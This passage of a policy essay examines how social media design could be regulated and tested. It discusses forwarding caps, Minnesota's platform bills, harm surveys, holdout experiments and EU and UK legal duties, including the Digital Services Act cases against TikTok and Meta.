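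The evidence that removal failed is weaker than these figures suggest. The estimate for pages is so uncertain that engagement could have fallen by as much as 72% or risen by as much as 90%. The increase in engagement in groups was not significant when the researchers compared it with the trend in provaccine groups. Vaccines also became available just as the removals began, which probably increased interest in the subject. The study gives good reason to examine the routes between pages, groups and feeds, but it didn't test what would happen if Facebook closed or narrowed them.

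WhatsApp has restricted how widely users can forward messages. It can't read the encrypted messages, but it can count how often users forward one. In 2019 it cut the worldwide forwarding limit from 20 chats at a time to five. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people.

Suppose everyone who gets a message forwards it to as many chats as the app allows, and each chat contains one new person. In the third round, the message reaches 8,000 people if the limit is 20 chats, 125 if the limit is five, and one if the limit is one. Real chains spread less evenly. When WhatsApp groups could have up to 256 members, forwarding a message to five full groups could reach 1,280 people at once.

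WhatsApp reported that the number of these highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within weeks of the 2020 change. The company had no control group, and copying and pasting a message resets its forwarding count to zero. We can tell from the figure that the limit changed how people used the forward button, but not whether they received or believed fewer rumours.

The closest randomised evidence comes from the 2020 election study, in which researchers hid all reshared posts from a random group among 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less of it. Judging by the figures in Prithvi Iyer's primer, their time on Facebook fell by only about 5%. Polarisation did not change.

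They also knew less about the news. Princeton SPIA quotes Andrew Guess, who led the study, as saying that people reshare more from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so resharing leaves people better informed on balance. The loss was clear among the participants but not statistically significant once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook users in general. A cap on forwarding is milder than hiding every reshared post. The experiment also left everyone else on Facebook free to reshare, so it can't show what happens when resharing slows across a whole network.

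### Daily limits on accounts

HF 4400 would have set two daily limits on activities such as commenting, messaging and resharing. For accounts less than 30 days old, the limit was the median for accounts on the platform. For all accounts, it was two standard deviations above the median. A platform could allow activity above the general limit but had to reduce its effect on other users. The limit didn't apply to conversations that the other person had clearly started and welcomed.

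Both formulas have problems. On many platforms, most people read and rarely post. If more than half of all accounts send no comments on a typical day, the median is zero, and a new user could not comment at all. The general limit can be too loose, because heavy posters, including spammers, raise it. If 999 of 1,000 accounts post once a day and one posts 1,000 times, the limit is about 64 posts. If ten of the accounts post 1,000 times each, it rises to about 200.

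A fixed number would avoid this, though it would need to differ between a messaging app and a video site. Spammers could also open accounts, leave them idle for 30 days and then use them all at once. That takes planning and many accounts, so the rule would still make it harder to flood a platform.

The trade group CCIA warned in *HF 4400/SF 4696 Undermines First Amendment Protections Held by All Minnesotans* (2024) that daily limits could cut off isolated people who depend on these platforms. The exemption for welcome conversations would have helped some of them, but not a newcomer looking for a support group. None of the experiments on ranking tested a daily limit, so they don't show how much harassment or spam one would prevent.

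### Contact from strangers

Most of the harm from unwanted messages occurs outside the feed. HF 4400 would have required platforms to block messages, comments and friend requests by default from anyone outside a user's "extended network", meaning the user's connections and their connections. Users could have changed the setting, but platforms could not have encouraged them to.

If a teenager has 200 friends and each of them has 200 others, up to 40,000 people in her extended network could still write to her. An adult who persuades one of her classmates to accept a friend request can write to her too. A stricter default would allow messages only from direct connections, but then a new pupil could not contact anyone in the class. One compromise might be to require several shared connections, which would make it harder for a stranger to reach her through a single careless friend.

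An official can easily check compliance with the rule by creating two unconnected accounts and trying to send a message from one to the other. But the rule would inconvenience people who want to hear from strangers, such as musicians or small businesses, because they would have to find the setting without any prompt from the platform. Project DISCO, CCIA's policy site, called the limits on contact, ranking and daily use "extremely heavy-handed".

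### What became of Minnesota's bill

Zack Stephenson, the bill's sponsor, wanted to put guardrails on what he called an "almost completely unregulated" sector, and the House commerce committee approved the bill, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. Opponents argued that it interfered with free speech. Withrow made this argument for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota HF 4400*.

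An act with the same name did pass in 2024, as part of a larger law, and took effect in July 2025 (Minnesota Legislature, *325M.30 Citation*, 2024). But it no longer included rules on how platforms rank posts or how much activity they allow. Its only enforceable duty is disclosure, and only the attorney general can bring a case (Minnesota Legislature, *325M.34 Enforcement Authority*, 2024).

Platforms must explain how they assess the quality of posts and users' expressed preferences, and how much weight they give these compared with other signals. They must also explain any limits on very active accounts, and publish how much the median account and the busiest ones post, comment and send messages. A later legislature could use these figures to check whether HF 4400's limit for new accounts would have been zero, and to choose a more sensible number.

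Minnesota took up ranking again in 2026, this time only for children. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* forbids platforms from showing users under 16 a feed based on their personal information. It also bans infinite scroll, autoplay and several other features for these users. Children and parents can sue, and may receive at least $10,000 if the company broke the law knowingly or recklessly.

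The ban doesn't cover posts from accounts a child has chosen to follow. A company could therefore press children to follow dozens of popular accounts when they sign up, and fill their feeds with those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that these early choices would keep affecting what the children see.

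## Measuring harm and testing whether a design rule works

If Minnesota's ban on infinite scroll and autoplay for children works, some measurable harm should fall, but nobody has settled which one. Traffic officials have records of deaths per mile and crash tests, and a platform regulator would need equivalents of both.

### Counting bad experiences

Meta has come closest to keeping such a record. In the summer of 2021, its researchers asked a random sample of Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, from spam to unwanted sexual advances. Each person answered questions about five of the 22, chosen at random, according to slides that later became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). About 52% had experienced at least one of their five in the previous seven days, so the share who had any of the 22 was almost certainly higher.

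*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds received an unwanted sexual advance in those seven days, 11% said someone had bullied them, and 21% saw posts that made them feel worse about themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director whose team created the survey, made the 13% figure public shortly before he testified to the Senate, according to The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*. The slides also show that, across all ages, 94% of the advances came from people the user didn't know, and 69% of those who received one said it had happened in private messages. These figures support limiting contact from strangers more than changing the feed.

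Facebook's published figures made the problem look much smaller, with only 0.08% of views going to posts that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. Both numbers could be accurate, because at that rate someone who sees 2,000 posts a week would come across one or two that break the rules. The survey also used a broad definition of bullying that included insulting people or leaving them out.

Outsiders can run surveys without a company's permission. The Neely Center has asked American adults the same questions about 16 services since 2023. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users in the wave ending in January 2025 had seen something in the past 28 days that they considered bad for the world. This question is a poor test of a design rule because two people with opposite politics could both say yes about opposite posts.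 Questions about unwanted contact or lost sleep depend less on opinion.

Repeating a survey shows whether harm is falling, but not why. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers in England and Wales and found that 61% had seen violent content on social media, down from 70% a year earlier. The fall may have happened because platforms changed their feeds or because people filmed fewer fights.

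| Possible measure | Divided by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences that users report | Users surveyed, over seven days | People forget, and disagree about what counts |
| Unwanted messages from strangers | Minors' accounts, or hours of use | Company logs can't show which messages were unwelcome |
| Use between midnight and 5 a.m. | Minors' accounts, on school nights | Some users lie about their age, and some would be awake anyway |

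Whether harm is measured per user or per hour of use can change which platform looks worse. Suppose 10% of one app's users report harassment in a week, against 6% of another's. The first app looks worse per user, but if people spend ten hours a week on the first and two on the second, the first has one report per 100 hours and the second has three. A rule that halved both viewing time and harassment would leave the hourly rate unchanged, so a regulator who published only that rate would miss the benefit.

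### Holding some users back

The nearest equivalent to a crash test is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get new features for a while. Instagram gave part of its survey both to a holdout group and to ordinary users, who had received six months of changes. The ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worries about privacy.

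Lubin and colleagues propose that courts require a universal holdout when lawsuits against platforms are settled or decided. A universal holdout is a group of users who get no product updates for perhaps six or twelve months, except those it would be unethical to withhold. Companies already test most changes one at a time, but these tests may miss small effects. If 100 changes each add ten seconds of use a night, together they add almost 17 minutes. Lubin and colleagues also want separate results for the heaviest users, such as the top 1%, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

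Short tests can also mislead. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), an account of industry practice, reports that at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more, but companies mostly run short tests and extrapolate. In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the recommender system kept adjusting to users' reactions, and over two months this outweighed and even reversed the intervention's intended effect.

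### Why ordinary A/B tests miss harm to others

Suppose a platform gives 1% of its users a button that makes it easier to mock someone's post, and each of them sends two extra insults a month. Nearly all the extra insults go to people without the button, who make up 99% of users. Both groups receive an average of 0.02 more insults per person each month, so the test shows no difference between them. If the company then gives everyone the button, users receive an average of two more insults each month.

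Statisticians call it interference when treating one person changes the results for another. Because of interference, an ordinary A/B test cannot detect externalities. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite a Facebook experiment in which the effect on others was welcome. Some American users could tell their friends they had voted and see how many others had. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends.

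Researchers can measure how a design change affects users' friends by randomising whole groups. If every pupil in one school gets a new default and every pupil in another keeps the old one, most of the effects on friends stay within each school. Randomising by region would work better for features that spread posts among strangers.

Companies have developed such methods for testing their own products. But the academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election experiments assigned people individually, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this pushed the measured effects towards zero. For example, people with a chronological feed still saw posts their friends had found through the usual feed. A trial that assigns people individually can still help someone who is thinking of taking a break alone, because their friends will stay on the platform, as participants' friends do in the trial.

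### How many people a test needs

Suppose 5% of teenagers receive an unwanted advance each week, and a regulator wants to know whether a new default cuts this to 4.5%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists. They also want 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The number of people in each group is then roughly:

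n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.045 × 0.955) ÷ (0.05 − 0.045)² ≈ 28,400

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

A large platform can easily assign 56,800 teenagers to two groups, but outside researchers would have to recruit and survey them. If they surveyed 10,000, about as many as the Youth Endowment Fund did, and split them evenly between the groups, they could reliably detect only a fall to about 3.8% or lower.

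Randomising whole schools increases the required sample again, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar experiences. Suppose each school has 1,000 pupils and 1% of the variation in harm lies between schools. The sample must then grow by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Each group needs roughly 312,000 pupils in 312 schools, more than almost any university team could recruit.

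A government could make such a trial much cheaper by phasing in a rule, with randomly chosen regions going first. Australia instead applied its minimum age for social media accounts to the whole country at once. *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026) describes the official evaluation, which follows more than 4,000 children and compares their answers before the law with those three months later. The researchers plan to keep following up for up to two years. Since the law took effect everywhere at once, they will find it hard to separate its effect from other changes, including the children getting older.

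### Social media and young people's mental health

Many supporters of design rules hope to improve young people's mental health as well as reduce unwanted messages. Some kinds of study support that hope much more than others.

Correlations between time spent using digital technology and well-being are tiny. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a leading sceptic, calls the predictive value of social media time "basically zero" once researchers account for personality, family and school. In Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), Masnick draws a similar conclusion from two studies. One followed about 25,000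 pupils in Greater Manchester and found no sign that heavier use led to more symptoms later. In the other, of about 100,000 Australian schoolchildren, moderate users did best.

Time spent on social media may be the wrong thing to measure. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents that looked at addiction-like use instead. The results suggest that such use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, though anxiety showed no similar cycle. Following the same people helps to show which problem came first, but something else, such as trouble at home, could still cause both.

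Deactivation trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to leave a platform. Hunt Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger trial before the 2020 election, users' emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations after six weeks off Facebook and 0.04 after six weeks off Instagram. However, the participants were adults, and most of their friends stayed on the platforms.

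Trials that only ask people to cut down provide less evidence about design. In Bradley and colleagues' experiments, which found no benefit, most people exceeded their daily caps even with reminders. Dolan (2026) reports in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* that participants in the first three experiments started at nearly three hours a day and cut only about 12 to 29 minutes. These experiments are good evidence that telling people to use an app less doesn't work, but they don't show what would happen if the app itself changed.

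Reviews of the trials disagree as well. Dolan cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 studies that found a modest average gain in well-being from restricting social media, and other reviews that put the effect near zero. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that such averages mix one-day breaks with breaks of several weeks, and that people may feel worse before they feel better. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point by comparison with smoking, where a two-week trial would find that quitting makes people irritable and heavier.

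Some groups may also benefit more than the average user. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes a study in which using social media less appeared to help frequent users who already had symptoms of depression or anxiety.

Phased roll-outs come closest to measuring what happens when a whole community joins a platform. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges over the next two years. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared student health surveys from colleges that got it earlier with surveys from those that got it later. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Facebook had no ranked feed, infinite scroll or autoplay during most of this period. The study suggests that a social network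 can harm a campus even without the features that design rules usually target.

Sceptics are right that an effect this small explains very little about any one teenager, but their opponents are right that it would still matter to a health ministry. Suppose 5% of students have severe distress, scores follow a bell curve, and everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations. The share with severe distress rises to about 5.9%, which is more than 90,000 extra students in a population of ten million.

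None of these studies isolates a feature that a legislator could regulate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would rather ask, for instance, whether engagement-based ranking leads teenagers to overuse a platform. More evidence on restrictions is coming, including from a British study that Cardiff University's *Impact of social media restrictions on young people's mental health* (2026) calls the world's largest of its kind. But better sleep alone could justify a limit on notifications at night, and researchers could measure any improvement in sleep within weeks.

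### Whether platforms are too complex for safety rules

Angel and boyd (2024), in *Techno-legal Solutionism*, argue that some bills invoke car safety but do something quite different. They criticize the duty of care in the 2023 version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which called for "reasonable measures" against harms including anxiety, depression and bullying. They accept specific requirements, such as limits on autoplay, and want lawmakers to consider what a "digital seatbelt" might be. But they compare a duty defined by outcomes to requiring car manufacturers to ensure that nobody ever distracts a driver and that no accident ever happens.

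Angel and boyd use the term "techno-legal solutionism" for the mistake of legally requiring a technical fix for a social problem. Bullying often begins at school, and children who suffer abuse offline are most at risk online. Engineers cannot make classmates include a lonely child or stop news of a disaster from making her anxious. Angel and boyd also fear that politicians would decide what counts as harm. One of the bill's sponsors had spoken of protecting minors from "the transgender", and LGBTQ groups worried that state attorneys general would use the duty against material that supports gay and transgender teenagers. Lawmakers might also neglect remedies with better evidence, such as mental health care.

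Supporters of design rules can answer part of this objection with the history of car safety. Driver error caused most crashes, but collapsing steering columns saved careless drivers as well as careful ones. Similarly, bullying that starts in a classroom may do less damage if an app doesn't deliver the insults at midnight. Comparing users with a holdout group can also measure what the design contributes, because trouble at home or school affects both groups equally. A rule that requires "reasonable measures" doesn't require platforms to prevent all harm.

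The bill didn't say which measures were reasonable, though, and it let the Federal Trade Commission issue only non-binding guidance. Angel and boyd are persuasive on this point. A company can't test whether it has done enough about depression, but it can test whether a default setting reduces messages from strangers. An official who checks that result has little room to pursue a political agenda.

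Howell objects that platforms are complex, whereas toys are merely complicated. This objection is a problem even for specific rules. In a complex system, the same encounter can turn out differently each time, so passing a test once may not predict the next result.

*Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?* (Howell, 2026) adds that makers and users discover the dangers of a new product together. The first playgrounds, for example, had no safety matting. Later, children who had learned to play on very safe equipment became overconfident and got hurt elsewhere. Howell therefore doubts that companies can design out harms before launch. If a platform proves harmful enough to an identifiable group, Howell would prefer an explicit, strictly enforced prohibition, with some duties for users and their carers.

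Traffic is complex in this sense too. Nobody can predict which driver will skid on a wet night, yet Kahane could estimate the effect of seat belts across thousands of crashes. The playground story is a good argument against approving a feed once and never checking it again, but a weaker argument against rules, since the matting was added after people saw children getting hurt. Platform companies can learn of such injuries sooner than playground builders could, if they look for them and report them.

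### Data access, audits and incident reports

Outsiders currently have trouble studying large platforms independently. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) calls them walled gardens, where researchers can't see what users were shown or which experiments the company is running at the same time. Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election study show how much this lack of visibility can matter.

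Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for internal data from very large platforms to study serious risks to society. The detailed procedure for these requests took effect in October 2025. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. Researchers may request the results of A/B tests, but they have no right to make the company run a new one. If a company tested how a notification affected teenagers' viewing time but collected no data on their sleep, researchers could learn only the effect on viewing time.

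In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Edelson backed in Scientific American, would have created a similar route. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data for those it approved. The 2023 version expired when that Congress ended.

Access to data is of little use if the data are wrong, so someone also has to audit them. An auditor could check that a holdout group really received no updates, that the company surveyed a random sample, and that nobody left out unfavorable results. Lubin and colleagues would give this job to court-appointed researchers. These researchers could examine individual records inside the company's systems and publish only totals to protect users' privacy. They would also independently ask users the same questions the company asked. If the company's survey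 found that 5% of teenagers had received unwanted advances and the outside survey found 12%, the company would have to explain the difference.

The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditors itself and charging the companies for the audits.

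A dangerous feature can hurt people between scheduled audits. Platforms could have a duty to report hazards immediately, as American manufacturers must do for hazardous products. A report might be required when an experiment shows that a change increased unwanted contact with minors by more than a set amount, or when several children are hurt copying the same challenge. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA in confidence, including their own mistakes, and get some protection from penalties, which encourages them to come forward. Engineers at platforms could have a similar channel.

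A duty to report known dangers can also discourage companies from looking for them. A company that stopped asking teenagers about sexual advances would have nothing to report, and would look safer than one that kept asking. The law would therefore have to require every large platform to ask a minimum set of questions each year, in the same wording.

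## Legal duties on design in the European Union, Britain and Australia

Minnesota's law names the features that platforms may not show to children. Britain and the European Union began instead with laws that require companies to look for dangers in their own services and act on them. These laws leave most of the detail to the company and the regulator. This requirement is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The people who first proposed it for platforms took much of the idea from workplace safety law.

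### A duty borrowed from the workplace

Before 1974, Britain had separate safety rules for factories, mines, shops and other workplaces. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year added a general duty on employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their business puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means an employer must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the danger. For example, an employer must buy a £200 guard for a saw that could cut off a finger, but needn't rebuild a factory for £10 million to prevent one sprained ankle a decade.

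Official codes of practice make the duty more definite, because an employer that ignores one has to show that it met the duty in another way. An employer on trial must also prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

In Great Britain, 651 employees died at work in 1974, compared with 124 workers in the year to March 2025. The Act did not cause all of the fall, since far fewer people now work in mines and heavy industry.

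In 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed a similar duty for large platforms in work for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. They compared a platform to a place open to the public, such as a theme park. The owner decides the layout, so the owner should make sure it doesn't hurt visitors. Companies would measure harm, publish a plan to reduce it, carry out the plan and measure again. The regulator would judge whether they had done enough, without ruling on individual posts.

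A general duty leaves more room for dispute on a platform than in a workshop, because a regulator looking at a feed usually can't tell what harm to expect as an inspector can from a saw without a guard.

### What Britain enacted

Parliament adopted much of this model in the Online Safety Act 2023, but tied it closely to content. Platforms must assess the risk that users will come across illegal material, and services that children are likely to use must also assess the risk from lawful material that is harmful to them. The Act lists the main kinds, including pornography, bullying and posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. Parliament dropped an earlier plan for similar duties over lawful posts that might harm adults.

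The Act treats design as something that can make this material more dangerous. When companies assess risks to children, they must consider features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has also told platforms to keep harmful material out of children's recommended feeds. But the Act offers little protection against overuse alone, because a teenager who loses sleep watching cooking videos has seen none of the listed material.

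The duties on illegal content in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025, and those protecting children took effect that July. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company that follows Ofcom's codes is treated as complying with the duties they cover, which gives it more certainty than a duty of care without codes would.

### How the Digital Services Act works

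The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For these, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The company assesses serious risks from its service's design and use every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include harm to physical and mental well-being.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.
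3. An independent auditor, whom the company hires, checks its compliance each year.
4. If the European Commission suspects a breach, it can open an investigation and demand internal documents.
5. The Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company may read the file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion.
6. The Commission can accept binding promises from the company or decide that it broke the law, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in court.

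Preliminary findings are therefore accusations that the company has yet to answer formally. News reports often treat them as verdicts.

Smaller platforms that minors can use also have a duty under Article 28 to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. Very small businesses are exempt. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what this duty means, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). The guidelines recommend making accounts private by default and turning off features that can contribute to excessive use. They are not binding, so a company can argue that it protects minors in another way.

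The Act does contain a few specific design rules. Very large platforms must offer a version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and no platform may use an interface that deceives or manipulates users. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court applied both rules to Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Meta's apps kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The court ordered Meta to respect the choice, and Meta appealed. The judges could rule quickly because they only had to compare the apps with the law, without deciding whether the profiled feed harmed anyone.

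### Three open cases

The Commission accused platforms of harmful feed design three times in 2026. By early December, it had not reached a final decision in any of these cases.

The first was against TikTok, in February. The European Commission doubted TikTok's screen-time tools and objected that the company's risk assessment had disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that a constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the largest possible fine about $11 billion.

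In July, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), which objected that Meta, like TikTok, had ignored information about minors' use at night. The Commission found that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta switches on for them by default, and that parental controls work only for parents with enough technical skill. It went further than it had with TikTok on one point, asking Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. It also wants effective screen-time breaks and a recommender system that relies less on engagement.

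The Associated Press' *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive* (2026) reports Meta's reply that it had introduced Teen Accounts since the investigation began. These accounts let parents block Instagram at night or limit it to 15 minutes a day. Offering these controls doesn't answer the objection that many parents won't manage to use them. Figures on how many teenagers have the limits switched on, and how much less they use the app at night, would settle much of the dispute.

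The third case, in November, again concerned TikTok. The Commission found that the company had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed repeatedly shows young people and vulnerable adults material that can harm their mental health. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company told the legal news service MLex that it gives users direct control over what they see.

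Lisa Dittmer, who researches children's digital rights at Amnesty International, welcomed the case. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty research in which an account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Tests like this show that the feed can produce such a stream, but they don't measure how many teenagers receive one.

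The November case is also the furthest from a pure design rule, because an inspector has to know what the videos are about.

A separate finding in July was that TikTok lets minors make their accounts public and can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). An official could check in minutes whether TikTok had fixed this.

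### Whether companies could have known

Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the cases over addictive design would unfairly punish companies for breaking a rule they could not have worked out in advance. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, but doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Morgan thinks the lack of published guidance could decide the cases in court. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks, and used a similar power for minors, but has issued none on addictive design in general.

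Morgan is more persuasive about the remedies than about the risk. The Act's introductory recitals mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction, so the companies had notice that they should examine that risk. If a company held data on minors' use at night and left that data out of its assessment, it can hardly blame the wording of the law. But no company could have learned from the Act that autoplay must be off by default.

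Domínguez de Olazábal recounts that the Commission has since decided against such a default in the Digital Fairness Act. This weakens the Commission's position, because Meta's lawyers can ask why the older, vaguer law should require more. The Commission could answer that a platform with tens of millions of users poses greater risks than an ordinary business, but it would still need evidence that a weaker measure wouldn't work on Instagram.

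The Commission fined X about 17 months after its preliminary findings, in a case about other parts of the Act. At the same pace, the first final decision on TikTok would come in July 2027, the one on Meta in December 2027 and the one on rabbit holes in spring 2028, with appeals after that.

Morgan suspects that the Commission mainly wants leverage. A company facing years of uncertainty may offer to redesign its service, which would give the Commission a result without winning the legal argument. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA* records that the Commission closed an earlier part of its TikTok investigation, on advertising, with binding commitments. A settlement could protect users years earlier than a judgment, but it would bind only the company that signed it, and outsiders would have little say in its terms.

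### Two proposals for more specific rules

The Commission has proposed two laws that would state more plainly what companies must do. Parliament and the Council can still change both.

| | Digital Services Act | EU KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed September 2026 | Proposed November 2026 |
| Who must comply | Online platforms, with the heaviest duties on the largest | Social networks, video-sharing services, games, app stores and chatbots | Businesses that sell or market to consumers |
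| Who is protected | All users, with an extra duty towards minors | Minors | All consumers |
| Endless feeds | Not mentioned by name | Not allowed for minors without meaningful breaks | Allowed, but users can mostly switch them off |

Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage "compulsive or excessive use" by minors. Galissaire lists the examples it gives:

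- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- features that make users return regularly or lose a benefit, which would seem to cover streaks.

Regulators can apply the general wording to features that don't exist yet, and companies can see from the examples what to change now. But "meaningful" needs a definition, because otherwise a token pause might qualify as meaningful.

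Other provisions cover recommender systems, contact with minors, spending and account settings, and some extend to AI companions. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the member states have traditionally been responsible for rules protecting young people from particular media content. The KIDS Act deals mostly with design and would apply directly across the EU. The distinction between design and content therefore matters in Europe too, because it affects which level of government may make the rules.

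The Digital Fairness Act is a consumer law and would protect adults too. It would apply to streaming services, online shops and booking sites as well as platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). A requirement to let users turn off autoplay could therefore apply to Netflix, which the rules for social media do not cover.

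Article 17 uses much the same test of compulsive or excessive use as the KIDS Act, which ITIF considers too broad. The proposal is stricter about other practices than about addictive features. It would ban manipulative interfaces outright and, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, turn virtual currencies off by default for minors until a parent approved them. The Commission proposes a protective default where children's money is at stake but leaves control of the feed mostly to users.

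The Commission could update the rules on manipulative and addictive design without a new law each time. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the whole list of banned practices, including those offline. The power would help the rules keep up with new features, but it would also let officials widen a ban without a full vote in Parliament.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply directly in every member state, so the Commission could enforce it itself in cases that affect much of the EU, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the act entered into force, which is short for such extensive redesign, according to the blog.

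The Commission estimates the prevented harm at €13.7 billion, or about €30 a year for each person in the EU, but that figure covers far more than addictive features.

In the Commission's 2025 consultation on the Act, 70% of respondents wanted binding rules on addictive design, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. People who answer such consultations tend to care about the subject already, so this is weak evidence of public opinion.

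*Konsultation zum EU Kids Act* (Kulbatzki and Müller, 2026) reports that business associations responding to the Commission's consultation warned of double regulation. A single infinite feed could fall under the Digital Services Act, the KIDS Act and consumer law at once, with different authorities in charge. The Commission acknowledges that these authorities would have to coordinate.

### Who has to prove what

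Under the Digital Services Act, companies write the risk assessments and choose the remedies, and the Commission then has to prove that the companies fell short, without clear standards to measure them against. Dittmer thinks this is the wrong job for regulators. She wants binding standards for platform design and companies to prove with specific evidence that they meet them.

The cases so far largely support her argument. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design. It had to examine internal documents, review research and interview experts before it could object to a feature that any user can see. Morgan makes nearly the same criticism from the companies' side, arguing that without a standard they don't know what to build.

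Shortly before the proposal for the KIDS Act came out, a Commission official said that its list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement of the Digital Services Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). An expert panel had recommended in July that companies should have to show that their services are safe for minors (MLex, 2026, *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says*). The KIDS Act would partly meet this recommendation by requiring compliance plans from very large platforms.

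Shifting the burden of proof matters more for feeds than for most products, because the evidence is often unclear. If research can't establish whether a feature harms teenagers, the side that has to prove its case will lose, and under present law that is usually the Commission. If companies had to prove that a feed is safe for every child, they would lose almost every time, and the rule would amount to a ban on feeds for children.

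A narrower burden of proof would be fairer. The law could require a company to prove that autoplay is off, or that a new default reduced messages from strangers. British employers already have a similar burden when they must prove that a further precaution wasn't reasonably practicable.

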